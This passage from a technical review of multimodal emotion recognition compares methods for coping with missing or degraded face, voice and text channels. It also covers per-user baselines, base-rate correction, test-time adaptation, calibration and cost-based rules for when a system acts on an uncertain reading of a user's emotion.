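In the random test on IEMOCAP, CoRe-KD scored 68.5 at the highest missing rate, where each clip should keep only about one channel. This is oddly high, since its three single-channel scores average 55.3 and even words on every clip gave only 67.5. The model also uses earlier turns in the dialogue, some of which will have kept their words, which may explain part of the gap. On MELD the corresponding figures are 54.2 and 55.5, as expected. The fixed test is the better guide to the method's gains.

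CoRe-KD also trains on misleading channels. It keeps a clip's words and label but replaces the voice, the video or both with those from a clip with a different label. On conflicts made in the same way, the student's summary stayed closer to the original clip than to the swapped one in 96.5 per cent of cases, up from 69.3 per cent without this training. The method also trains the model to rely on the words whenever the channels disagree, which is a mistake when a user says "I'm fine" in a strained voice.

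Distillation requires a second round of training and complete recordings for the teacher, but the finished product needs only the student.

### Gating by estimated quality

A *gate* multiplies a channel's features by a number between 0 and 1, so that a poor channel counts for less. *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (Kim and Riggan, 2026) tests gates on Aff-Wild2, a set of 594 YouTube videos. Its models predict valence and arousal from face and voice, and are scored by concordance correlation, averaged over the two ratings.

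For each clip, a small network averages a channel's features over time and outputs a quality value q. It has no labels for quality. It learns from the emotion task, so q should be high when a channel helps the prediction. The same value sets how often training drops the channel:

chance of dropping = 0.40 − 0.35 × q

The software drops channels only during training, about 9 per cent of the time for a channel with a q of 0.9 and 33 per cent of the time for one with a q of 0.2. If it would drop both channels, it keeps the one with the higher q. The gate stays on after training. It adds about 66,000 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the fusion network, and increases computation by under 2 per cent.

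Kim and Riggan compared this with an *energy-based* gate, which has no learned parameters and estimates quality from the size of the feature values. They tried three *backbones*, the networks that turn video frames into features, and ran each version ten times. To simulate a missing channel, they set its features to zero.

| Backbone and method | Both channels | Video only | Voice only | Lost without voice | Lost without video |
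|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViViT, no protection | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.010 | 19.2% | 96.5% |
| ViViT, energy-based gate | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.010 | 19.2% | 96.5% |
| ViViT, plain dropout | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 8.6% | 93.5% |
| ViViT, learned gate and dropout | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.032 | 7.5% | 89.6% |
| VideoMAE, no protection | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.021 | 31.1% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE, plain dropout | 0.382 | 0.334 | 0.030 | 12.7% | 92.1% |
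| VideoMAE, learned gate and dropout | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.052 | 9.7% | 86.8% |
| I3D, no protection | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.021 | 71.3% | 91.3% |
| I3D, plain dropout | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 40.0% | 57.2% |
| I3D, learned gate and dropout | 0.286 | 0.188 | 0.175 | 34.4% | 38.8% |

The energy-based gate alone did not help. With ViViT and VideoMAE, the gated model degraded exactly like the unprotected one, and with I3D it did slightly worse. The magnitude of the features is evidently a poor indicator of how much emotion they carry.

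Most of the protection against losing the voice channel came from dropout. With ViViT, plain dropout cut the performance loss from 19.2 to 8.6 per cent, and the learned gate with its own dropout scheme cut it to 7.5. The gate's remaining advantage, 0.284 against 0.271, is less than half the typical variation between runs, so plain dropout is the better first choice for a developer.

Performance still dropped sharply without the video. With the learned gate and dropout, the score fell by 89.6 per cent with ViViT and 86.8 per cent with VideoMAE. Using the energy-based gate with the same dropout scheme made almost no difference with ViViT (89.5 per cent) but reduced the loss to 78.1 per cent with VideoMAE, the smallest of any method on that backbone. The loss of 7.5 to 34.4 per cent that the abstract reports for a missing channel therefore applies only when the voice is missing. I3D lost less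 in relative terms, but its score with the voice alone was only 0.175. Nobody trained a comparable model on the voice alone, so it's unclear how much of this loss a voice-only model would have avoided.

The learned gate is more promising for less expressive users than a check on picture quality, because it estimates how useful a channel is. In principle, it could learn to give less weight to a sharp picture of a still face. Kim and Riggan didn't test this, and a gate trained mostly on expressive faces may have learned to treat a still one as good evidence of calm.

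### Identity in the emotion features

Kim and Riggan also found that the features used to estimate emotion can identify people. They compared the features of two clips to judge whether both showed the same person. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal. Random guessing gives 0.5.

On AFEW-VA, which contains clips of 67 actors, the error rate for recognising people was 0.166 using features from the ViViT backbone. It rose to 0.292 after fusion and to 0.465, close to chance, for the final valence and arousal scores. Before ViViT was trained on emotion, the rate for its features was 0.316, so this training had made them more useful for recognising people. VideoMAE showed no such change.

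A dedicated face recogniser had an error rate of 0.022, so the emotion features identify people only weakly. The result for actors is based on only 99 matching pairs, and clips of the same actor may share a film, costume or lighting. On a larger collection of 1,595 people, the backbone's error rate was higher, at 0.29.

The leak comes from the backbone, and neither the gate nor the dropout removes it. A company that stores these features, for example to retrain its model, should protect them as it would pictures of faces. Storing only the two final scores reveals much less. Features that identify people may also help explain why speaker leakage inflates test scores.

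### Experts for different channels

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for every combination of channels and switch between them. This takes three models for two channels, seven for three and 31 for five. A *mixture of experts* avoids this growth by sharing small networks, called experts, across combinations and learning how much to use each one.

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical MoE*, give every channel its own bank of experts. For a channel with features x,

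weights = softmax(W x + b)

output = Σ weight_k × expert_k(x)

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model learns W and b. If the channel is missing, x is zero, so the model uses default weights that depend only on b. An attention step then combines the channels, and a second bank of experts specialises in different emotional patterns.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on DEAP, a dataset in which 32 people watched music videos while researchers recorded their brain activity and other body signals, and also filmed some of their faces. The concordance correlation fell from 0.970 with complete input to 0.837 with 35 per cent of channels missing and 0.742 with 40 per cent missing. With 35 per cent missing, the best of three competing methods fell to 0.605.

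Those scores come from people who also appeared in the training data. When Zhu and colleagues held each person out of training, the average fell to 0.657 even with no input missing. Testing on new users therefore lowered the average more than twice as much as removing 35 per cent of the input, which matters because products constantly get new users.

Other results for mixtures of experts are worse. *MuteBench* (2026) compared six fusion designs on nine mostly medical datasets, at two missing rates each. Mixtures of experts lost the most accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons. At a 50 per cent missing rate, their AUC fell by 0.113 on one hospital dataset but by 0.014 on WESAD, which covers stress and emotion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their experts and routing add computation. For a product with two channels, three ordinary models are probably easier to build and check.

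### Constraints on the shape of the features

The last family changes how the model arranges its internal features. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, scale each channel's features to length 1 and add two penalties during training. One applies when the features of two channels from the same clip are too far apart:

agreement penalty = max(0, distance − τ)²

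The distance runs from 0 to 2, and τ is a tolerance. The other penalty discourages different clips from having nearly identical features within a channel:

spread penalty = log(average of exp(−t × distance²)) over pairs of clips

where t sets how close two clips must be before the penalty matters. Neither penalty adds any cost once training is over.

On CREMA-D, these penalties raised accuracy from 77.7 to 79.4 per cent with face and voice together, from 70.3 to 72.1 with the face alone and from 62.2 to 63.0 with the voice alone. When Xia and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the audio from the training data, the penalties raised combined accuracy by 2.2 points. With 90 per cent or more removed, the effect was mixed. Audio was scarce only in training, and the combined model still had both channels in the test.

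The tolerance matters for people whose face and voice don't match. With no tolerance (τ = 0), training pushes the face features to match an angry voice even if the face shows nothing, so the model has to rely on irrelevant details in the picture. In a separate test on CREMA-D, accuracy was 75.6 per cent with no tolerance, 76.5 with a tolerance of 0.125 and 74.6 with a tolerance so large that the penalty never applied. These small differences favour allowing some disagreement.

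### CIDer and distribution shift

Most of these experiments use training and test clips from the same collection. Zhong and colleagues instead tested their method, CIDer, with missing input and a distribution shift together. They used CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, two collections of YouTube videos in which people give opinions, and the task was to classify each clip as positive or negative.

CIDer learns to handle missing input by distillation, with one network as both teacher and student. It first learns from a complete clip, then from the same clip with random words, slices of sound and video frames removed. Its loss on the damaged clip is

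loss = label error + α × reconstruction + β × attention + γ × joint

The last three terms compare the damaged clip's rebuilt features, pattern of attention between channels, and final combined features with those of the complete clip. A single model handles every missing rate. Excluding its language encoder, it has about 248,000 weights, compared with 6.5 million for LNLN, a strong competing model.

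For the shift, Zhong and colleagues divided the clips so that the link between words and labels differed between training and test. If "movie" mostly appeared in negative training clips, for example, a model might wrongly treat it as a negative word. To counter this, CIDer makes a second prediction from a copy of the transcript that keeps only common words with an uneven spread across the labels. It then subtracts part of that prediction:

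final score = score(full text) − τ × score(suspect words)

Here τ sets how much to subtract. Another step during training reduces the effect of unequal numbers of positive and negative clips. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | CMU-MOSI | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete clips, no shift | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Complete clips, shifted words | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Damaged clips, no shift | 72.1 | 76.0 |
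| Damaged clips, shifted words | 65.8 | 64.6 |

The scores for damaged clips are averages over missing rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so they include cases where the model had almost nothing to use. On MOSI, missing channels and new data together lowered the score by 20.6 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate drops (22.6). On MOSEI, they lowered it by 20.9 points, although the separate drops add up to only 16.3. A developer who tests the two problems separately could underestimate the combined loss.

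CIDer beat LNLN by 3.4 points on MOSI with both problems present, but by only 0.3 on MOSEI. It's also hard to tell which parts helped, because removing either half of the correction for shifted words lowered the MOSI score by about 4 points, while removing both lowered it by less than 2. Differences of a couple of points in these tests may well be noise.

Zhong and colleagues changed which words go with which labels but not how expressive people's faces and voices were, so this shift does not resemble a move to less expressive users. The speakers in both halves of the data were addressing an audience on YouTube.

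The test could hardly have detected an effect of less expressive faces anyway. On MOSI without the shift, CIDer scored 86.3 per cent from words alone and 86.4 per cent with all three channels. From the voice, the face or both, it scored 57.8 per cent, the same as always choosing the more common answer. To test for expressivity, a developer could instead split a dataset's speakers by how expressive they are, train on the more expressive half and test on the other.

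### Lip video in a spoken dialogue

AV-Dialog, the dialogue model by Chen and colleagues, shows how a second channel can help when the sound is degraded. They tested it on InterAct, a collection of filmed two-person conversations, with clean sound, with music or background chatter, and with one to four other people talking over the user.

| Measure and input | Clean | Background noise | Other speakers |
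|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors, sound only | 28.6% | 68.0% | 92.2% |
| Word errors, lips only | 67.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Word errors, both | 16.3% | 37.4% | 30.8% |
| Well-timed replies, sound only | 73.2% | 70.2% | 65.8% |
| Well-timed replies, lips only | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Well-timed replies, both | 74.5% | 78.3% | 78.8% |

A reply counted as well timed if it began between 2 seconds before and 3 seconds after the user's turn ended, a range that covers about 90 per cent of the human replies in these conversations. Lip video barely improved timing when the sound was clean, but added 13 points when other people were talking. Lip video reduced word errors in every condition, and the combined model always did better than either channel alone.

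The reduction from 92.2 to 30.8 per cent may overstate the improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same sound-only model has an error rate of 63.4 per cent with other speakers. From that baseline, the improvement would be about 33 percentage points, which is still substantial.

Part of the benefit depends on the sound encoder. Many speech models use an encoder that keeps the content of speech and discards the qualities of the speaker's voice. With such an encoder, the audio-visual model had an error rate of 67.0 per cent when other people were talking. Chen and colleagues used an encoder that preserves those qualities, which helps the model follow one speaker among several.

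Each row of the table comes from a model trained for that row's input. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the audio-visual model performs with sound alone if the camera fails. A developer would need to test that separately, or keep the sound-only model as a backup.

Chen and colleagues warn that poor light, a hand over the mouth or a turned head can spoil the lip video. They report no results for people whose lips move little. Someone with Parkinson's disease may have a quiet voice as well as little lip movement, so lip video might help them less in a noisy room, where they need it most.

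### From an absent face to a still one

None of these experiments directly tests users who express little. IEMOCAP, MELD and CREMA-D contain actors, the YouTube collections contain people addressing an audience, and DEAP was recorded in a laboratory. Researchers blanked, damaged or swapped channels in these clips, so a model that does well has learned to cope with altered channels in expressive recordings.

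Modality dropout, which blanks a channel in some training clips, may not prepare a model for less expressive users. In the earlier example, actors kept their faces still in 5 per cent of angry clips and 50 per cent of others, so the model learned that a still face lowers the odds of anger tenfold. Blanking the face in some clips doesn't change this ratio in the rest. However often training hides the face, the model will still misread an angry user who keeps a still face in front of a working camera.

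Replacing the face instead of hiding it would change the ratio. Suppose the developer picks half the training clips regardless of emotion, swaps the face in each for a still one from the same speaker, and keeps the label. Still faces then appear in 52.5 per cent of angry clips and 75 per cent of others, a ratio of 0.7. With the tense voice from that example, the estimated probability of anger rises from 9 to 41 per cent. If the developer swaps 80 per cent of faces, the ratio is 0.9 and the estimate is 47 per cent, the correct answer for those users.

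Swapping in still faces doesn't change what a moving face means, because the swaps remove angry and other moving faces in equal proportion. The number of swaps should be based on recordings of users, since too many would teach the model to ignore stillness in people for whom it does mean something. Swapped video also won't match the speech, so a model that uses lip movements would need the original expressions weakened instead. Nobody has measured how well this works on real users.

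Distillation could also work here with a similar change. The teacher would receive the original clip and the student a version with the expression weakened, so the student would learn what faint signs tend to mean. CoRe-KD's swaps are already close to this, but the replacements should come from neutral clips rather than clips with a conflicting emotion. In scripted recordings, where the words don't indicate the emotion, the developer should also swap only one channel at a time, because replacing both face and voice would leave no evidence of it.

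A learned gate would need quiet clips in its training data, and probably a measure of how far the face moves from the user's resting level. The same measure could route still faces to a separate expert. With bounded agreement, a larger tolerance may suit users whose voice and face often differ.

Reconstruction is the least useful method for less expressive users. The camera has already recorded the user's face, and replacing it with the expression an actor would have made invents evidence.

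### Choosing by type of failure

| What goes wrong | Start with | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user refuses the camera for a whole session | A separate model trained on the remaining channels | One model for each combination |
| A channel comes and goes | Modality dropout, at about 15 per cent to begin with | Some accuracy when every channel works |
| The same, and dropout isn't enough | Distillation from a model with every channel | Complete recordings and a second round of training |
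| Short gaps within a channel | Hiding single words, sounds and frames in training, as CIDer does | Results mostly reflect lost words |
| Noise or other voices, with the mouth in view | Lip video, with noise mixed into the training sound | Less help when the mouth is hidden or hardly moves |
| Quality changes from moment to moment | A learned gate combined with dropout | Little proven gain over dropout alone |
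| Few training recordings of one channel | Penalties with a tolerance for disagreement | Mixed results when the channel is very scarce |
| The face is in view but hardly moves | Still-face swaps or weakened expressions, mixed with user recordings | Untested on real users |

Any method should at least match a model trained only on the remaining channels. When the words carry most of the information, as they did on MOSI and MELD, a better microphone or transcription system will probably help more than any method for handling missing facial information.

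## Adjusting to each user and acting on uncertain readings

None of these training methods shows a model how a particular user looks and sounds at rest. Collecting that information during the user's first few minutes with a product is the easiest adjustment available.

### The user's own baseline

The calculation is

adjusted cue = (cue − user's normal average) / user's normal standard deviation

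Subtracting the average removes fixed differences between people, such as brows that always sit low.

Dividing the cue by each user's standard deviation helps people whose whole range is small. In the anger detector from earlier sections, the cue averages 0 in neutral turns and 2 in actors' angry turns, with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags anything above 1. One user's anger raises the cue by only 0.8, but her turns also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The detector catches 31 per cent of her angry turns. After the software divides by 0.4, her angry turns average 2 and the detector catches 84 per cent, the same as for actors. Another user's anger also raises the cue by 0.8, but her turns vary as much as an actor's, so her anger is harder to separate from her neutral speech, and dividing by her standard deviation of 1 doesn't help.

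Even a very short baseline can help. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) describes a speech model that receives one neutral recording of the speaker, two seconds of silence, and then the utterance to classify. Adding the neutral recording improved accuracy noticeably, though training on one to three labelled examples of each emotion from the same speaker worked better. In *Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition Based on Syllable-Level Feature Extraction* (2022), starting without the average for a new setting cut accuracy by up to 30 per cent. Normalising each speaker separately gave the best results, although the paper calls them inconclusive.

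The anger detector gives a rough idea of how much speech is enough. Assume that people's resting levels differ with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the product subtracts an average taken over some number of neutral turns. Across many users, the AUC (the chance that an angry turn scores higher than a neutral one) would be:

| Neutral turns in the baseline | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
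| 5 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.92 |

Five turns give most of the benefit of subtraction. Scaling needs more turns, because a standard deviation estimated from five turns is typically off by about 35 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for 25 turns. At six seconds a turn, 25 turns is two and a half minutes of speech. For video, recording length matters more than the number of frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A minute or so of talking and a minute of listening is a sensible minimum.

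A baseline recorded while the user was upset can do more harm than having none. If the detector takes its baseline from the start of a call and the caller is already angry, her angry turns score 0 instead of 2 because they match her baseline, and the detector catches 16 per cent of them. If half of the baseline turns were angry, it catches 50 per cent.

People who ring a complaints line are often upset from the start of the call, so their baselines should come from earlier calls, or at least from routine moments such as reading out an account number. Similarly, if a companion robot updates a patient's baseline every week, the baseline will gradually come to include a slow slide into depression, so the robot should also keep the old baseline for comparison.

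### Correcting for base rates

The next adjustment needs no recordings of the individual user, only an estimate of how often each emotion occurs in use. For each emotion, the developer multiplies the model's output by the ratio of the new base rate to the one in training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

corrected probability ∝ model's probability × (rate in use / rate in training)

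Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of four emotions is used where 80 per cent of turns are neutral and the other three emotions share the rest equally:

| Emotion | Model's output | Rate in use / rate in training | Product | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.5 | 0.067 / 0.25 | 0.133 | 12% |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.960 | 84% |
| Sad | 0.1 | 0.067 / 0.25 | 0.027 | 2% |
| Happy | 0.1 | 0.067 / 0.25 | 0.027 | 2% |

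The most likely emotion changes from angry to neutral. Base rates can also vary from turn to turn. Anger is more common just after the system has failed twice, so a separate base rate for those turns would make the correction more accurate.

As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, this kind of correction assumes that only the base rates have changed and that each class still looks the same. Users who show less violate that assumption. In the anger detector, suppose 5 per cent of turns are angry and the developer knows it, but users' angry turns average 0.8 where actors' average 2:

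| Cue | Probability of anger after the base-rate correction | True probability for these users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 74% | 30% |

The corrected model assigns too high a probability to calm on quiet turns and to anger on loud ones, and no base rate can fix both errors.

Developers often don't know what the base rate will be in use. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002 for estimating it from unlabelled data. The software starts with the training rates, corrects every output with them, and averages the corrected outputs to get new rates. It then repeats the correction and averaging with the new rates until they stop changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method needs a well-calibrated and reasonably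 accurate model.

Weak expression also makes this estimate inaccurate. The error is easy to calculate for an older method, which estimates the share of angry turns from the share the model flags and the model's known hit and false-alarm rates. If 20 per cent of the quiet users' turns are angry, the detector flags 21 per cent of all turns. Using the hit rate for actors, the method would estimate that only 8 per cent are angry. The iterative method would err in the same direction. The product would then apply the underestimate to every turn and detect even less anger. Labelling a few hundred turns from real users is safer.

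### Updating the model in use

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is in use, with unlabelled input from its users. A common method, Tent, adjusts some of the weights to make the model's outputs more decisive. It minimises their entropy,

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

which is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one label has all of them. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the reasoning behind it: many shifts make a model less confident without changing which class it predicts. That may be true of a blurred photograph. For an angry user with a level voice, however, the model may give neutral 60 per cent and angry 30. Lowering the entropy pushes neutral towards 100.

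Results on emotional speech are discouraging. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) compared 11 methods for adapting a model trained on the scripted half of IEMOCAP to the improvised half. Accuracy was 51.3 per cent without adaptation and 51.5 with the best methods. The six entropy-based methods averaged 49.7, and one fell to 46.1. The researchers suggest that pushing a model towards one confident answer works poorly for emotion because emotional expression is often ambiguous.

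Dong and colleagues describe the improvised speech in this test as typically more intense than the scripted speech, so the shift was also in the opposite direction from the one quiet users would cause. Adapting to individual speakers brought gains of at most 0.5 points on IEMOCAP and 1.3 on RAVDESS. When a model trained on IEMOCAP was tested on RAVDESS, T3A raised accuracy from 37.8 to 43.8 per cent. T3A leaves the encoder unchanged. For each emotion, it averages the features of the turns the model is most confident about and uses that average as the new reference point. LAME, which also leaves the weights unchanged, lowered accuracy to 28.7 per cent in the same test.

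Multimodal methods have produced larger gains. *Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (Li and Feng, 2025) presents BriMPR, which adds a few adjustable inputs to each channel's encoder and leaves the rest of the model frozen. It tunes these inputs until the average and spread of each channel's features match those from the training data. It also hides half of one channel and trains the model to reach the answer it gave with everything visible. *Bridging the Gap for Test-Time Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents CASP, which drops whole channels at random so that the model learns to produce similar features without them. CASP then retrains the model on its own predictions, using only those that stayed stable during training.

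Both teams trained on CMU-MOSI, the English YouTube collection, and tested on CH-SIMS, a Chinese one. The task was to decide whether each clip was positive or negative:

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| BriMPR | 46.0% | 58.2% |
| Tent, same model as BriMPR | 46.0% | 38.1% |
| READ, a multimodal method, same model | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| CASP, channels combined late | 39.2% | 51.3% |
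| CASP, channels combined early | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| Plain self-training, channels combined early | 36.8% | 34.8% |

With two classes, always giving the more common answer would score at least 50 per cent, so gains of 12 points are less impressive than they sound. BriMPR raised a model from slightly worse than guessing to somewhat better, and CASP raised one from much worse than guessing to about as good. In the opposite direction, from Chinese to English, BriMPR gained only 0.9 points. The change of language probably accounts for most of the shift, so the results provide little evidence about expressivity.

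BriMPR's matching step also poses a risk if the training clips were expressive and most users are calm, because stretching the users' features to the same spread could make ordinary variation look like emotion. In *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish channels that have become unreliable from those that are missing. When channels disagree, their method corrects the one it rates as less reliable. If a user says something cheerful with a serious face, correcting the face channel would help, but the method might correct the words instead.

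### Drifting towards "neutral"

Self-updating models can drift until they predict only a few classes. If most users are calm and 95 of 100 turns are neutral, those turns dominate the update, which also shifts predictions for the other five towards neutral. The next update then starts from a model that already favours neutral. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same process in images, where a model can come to label an object as part of the large background behind it.

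*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured the effect using damaged photographs, with 50 of the 1,000 classes supplying about 84 per cent of the images at any time. With fast updates, the model collapsed in two of three runs and its error rate averaged 86.8 per cent. The paper's method, SCALAR, rescales a queue of recent predictions so that each class receives a set share, then trains the model on the results. This cut the error rate to 48.1 per cent. With slow updates, the error rate was 47.5 per cent without SCALAR and 49.1 per cent with it, so slow updating alone prevented most of the harm.

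SCALAR gives every class an equal share by default. In a product with four emotions and 80 per cent neutral turns, that would train the model to label most neutral turns as emotional. The shares should instead follow estimates of the base rates, though these are difficult to obtain.

Drift towards neutral is especially hard to notice with quiet users. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that, without labels, nobody can tell a collapsed model from a good one processing skewed data. Among users as calm as those in the virtual-coach study, a model that labelled nearly everything calm could be working well or have stopped detecting emotion. The paper proposes restoring earlier weights whenever predictions become too one-sided, even though this risks some false alarms.

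For faces, Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, show what happens when a model adapts to one person using only neutral video. They trained a network to distinguish pain from a neutral state in 77 people who received painful heat, then adapted it separately to each of 10 others. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

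| Adaptation data | SHOT | NRC | DSFDA (their method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Neutral video of the user | 50.4 | 60.3 | 80.2 |
| The same, plus one picture from each of the 77 training people | 79.1 | 79.5 | 81.9 |

When given only neutral video, two standard methods made the model worse, and SHOT reduced its performance to about chance. DSFDA avoids this by generating images of the user showing pain, which combine her identity with other people's expressions.

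In the last row, SHOT and NRC came within 3 points of DSFDA when they also received a stored picture from each training person, which suggests a simpler solution. But on a second pain dataset, they remained 12 to 20 points behind DSFDA. Storing the pictures also raises privacy problems that adaptation without training data was supposed to avoid.

Sharafi and colleagues found that their method still struggled with subtle expressions, particularly in older people. This would be expected if the generated pictures show how other people express pain. A full set of labelled recordings from each user raised accuracy to 95.2 per cent, so users' own expressions contained much more information than any of these methods recovered.

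For most products with quiet users, it is probably best to keep the model's weights fixed during use, adjust baselines and base rates, and retrain occasionally on labelled recordings.

### Confidence and abstention

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the readings it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. A model calibrated on actors doesn't stay calibrated on users. Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, note that emotion networks tend to be overconfident even without such a change in speakers.

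Labelled recordings of users can repair this cheaply. In the anger detector, the correct log-odds for quiet users are

0.4 × model's log-odds + 0.48

before any correction for the base rate. For a cue of 3, the model's log-odds of 4 become 2.08. With a base rate of 5 per cent, that gives a 30 per cent probability of anger, which is correct, instead of 74. A developer can estimate the two numbers from a few hundred labelled turns, a method known as Platt scaling. It makes the probabilities accurate but doesn't separate anger from calm any better.

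Once the probabilities are reliable, the product can *abstain*, or give no reading when its confidence is too low. Without calibration, abstention misses confident misreadings of less expressive users. The model in the earlier example that treated a still face as evidence of calm gave an angry user a 91 per cent chance of not being angry, so a product that abstained below 80 per cent would still give that reading.

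*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels that should contain the correct one a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent. The steps, for 99 labelled clips kept out of training, are:

1. For each clip, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, for n clips and an allowed error rate α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
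3. For a new turn, include every label whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

If the 90th score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. For the uncorrected output in the base-rate example (angry 0.5, neutral 0.3, sad 0.1, happy 0.1), the set contains angry and neutral. The product might act only when the set contains a single label. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give abstaining classifiers error guarantees.

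The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as the condition that reordering the data does not change their joint probability. Clips from actors followed by turns from users do not meet this condition.

If the developer calibrates the anger detector on equal numbers of actors' angry and neutral turns, its prediction set contains the correct label for 90 per cent of each. With quiet users, the set includes "angry" for only 53 per cent of angry turns. If 5 per cent of these users' turns are angry, the set still contains the correct label for 88 per cent of their turns overall, so a developer who checked only that figure would see almost nothing wrong.

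Calibrating on users' recordings, separately for each emotion, restores the 90 per cent, but "angry" then appears in the set for 68 per cent of neutral turns. The larger sets are correct because the cue carries so little information.

Yu and colleagues try to relax the exchangeability assumption by requiring it only within small batches, and report that coverage held up when they calibrated on IEMOCAP and tested on another acted collection, TESS. However, their procedure updates after each prediction using the correct label, which a live product rarely has unless it prompts the user for it.

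### When to act

Suppose a system can respond to anger, for example by apologising or fetching a human agent. Responding to a user who isn't angry costs F (a false alarm), and failing to respond to one who is costs M (a miss). If the probability of anger is p, the expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − p) × F
- not acting: p × M

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

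If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, the system should act when p exceeds 1 / 5, or 20 per cent. In the base-rate example, the uncorrected 50 per cent is above that threshold, but the corrected 12 per cent is below it. Acting would have an expected loss of 0.88 and not acting 0.47, so the system should carry on. A miss would have to be about 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm before acting became worthwhile. In a hospital, where missing a distressed patient might be 20 times as bad, the threshold would be about 5 per cent, and the system should respond to the same reading.

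The rule depends on an accurate probability. For the still-faced user with a tense voice, the actor-trained model gave a probability of 9 per cent, when the correct figure was 47 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the system would fail to help this user when it should.

### Choosing a fallback

Most products have more than two options. The developer can give each option a cost for angry and calm users and choose the lowest expected cost. These costs are invented, and the last column uses the corrected probability of 11.6 per cent:

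| Response | Cost if the user is calm | Cost if the user is angry | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply neutrally | 0 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Ask the user | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Hand over to a person | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |

Asking is now the best choice. With these penalties, the system should reply neutrally below 9 per cent, ask between 9 and 41 per cent, and hand over above 41 per cent.

A neutral reply is a reasonable default for casual conversation, where a wrong guess about someone's mood can be more awkward than no guess. It works badly for a patient whose low mood never shows, because she will keep receiving neutral replies.

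Relying on words means dropping the face or voice from the estimate. In the robot study by Dragut and colleagues, words were a better guide than the face, but the product still needs one of the other responses for people who hide their feelings in what they say.

Handing over to a human agent is the safest option for the individual user, but false alarms limit its use. In the earlier example with weak cues and 5 per cent anger, the detector flags 172 of every 1,000 turns, and only 21 of those are angry. Few call centres could staff that many handovers. Handover is more practical after a second sign of trouble, such as a repeated request or the user's own answer to a question.

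Whether asking is better depends heavily on how much a needless question annoys people. If the penalty for asking a calm user is 0.5 instead of 0.3, a neutral reply becomes the better choice at 11.6 per cent.

Little research addresses that drawback directly. In the closest studies, questions about feelings were part of the experiment, not a feature of the product. Dragut and colleagues had users mark their emotion on a chart after each conversation. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) asked people to describe their feelings in a sentence or two after each delivery by a robot. It compared a fixed, neutral apology for delays with one adapted to what software inferred from video. When the software described a reserved expression and a lack of enthusiasm, the robot apologised sincerely for a "significant delay". When it described seriousness or interest, the robot apologised for a "brief" delay.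 A user who was concentrating could easily receive either apology.

People seem to like systems that respond to emotion. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), participants who used an emotionally sensitive chatbot rated it as more capable, trustworthy and supportive than others rated an insensitive one, and were more willing to use it again. This shows a benefit of responding well, but it doesn't establish how people react to a question prompted by a misreading.

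*Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) offers a study design that could settle whether to ask or reply neutrally. A well-being robot met people at their workplace once a week for four weeks, made planned mistakes, and repaired them with or without empathy. Participants rated their trust in the robot each time and gave interviews at the end. A developer could compare asking and replying neutrally in the same way, and would also learn whether users who welcome a question in the first week are tired of it by the fourth.

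Until someone does, it seems wiser to ask about the task than about feelings. Asking "Did I get that right?" is useful whether the user is angry, confused or only thinking, and doesn't accuse her of anything. Her answer is also a label that the developer can use, with permission, to improve her baseline and the model's calibration.

### Giving the emotion to the dialogue model

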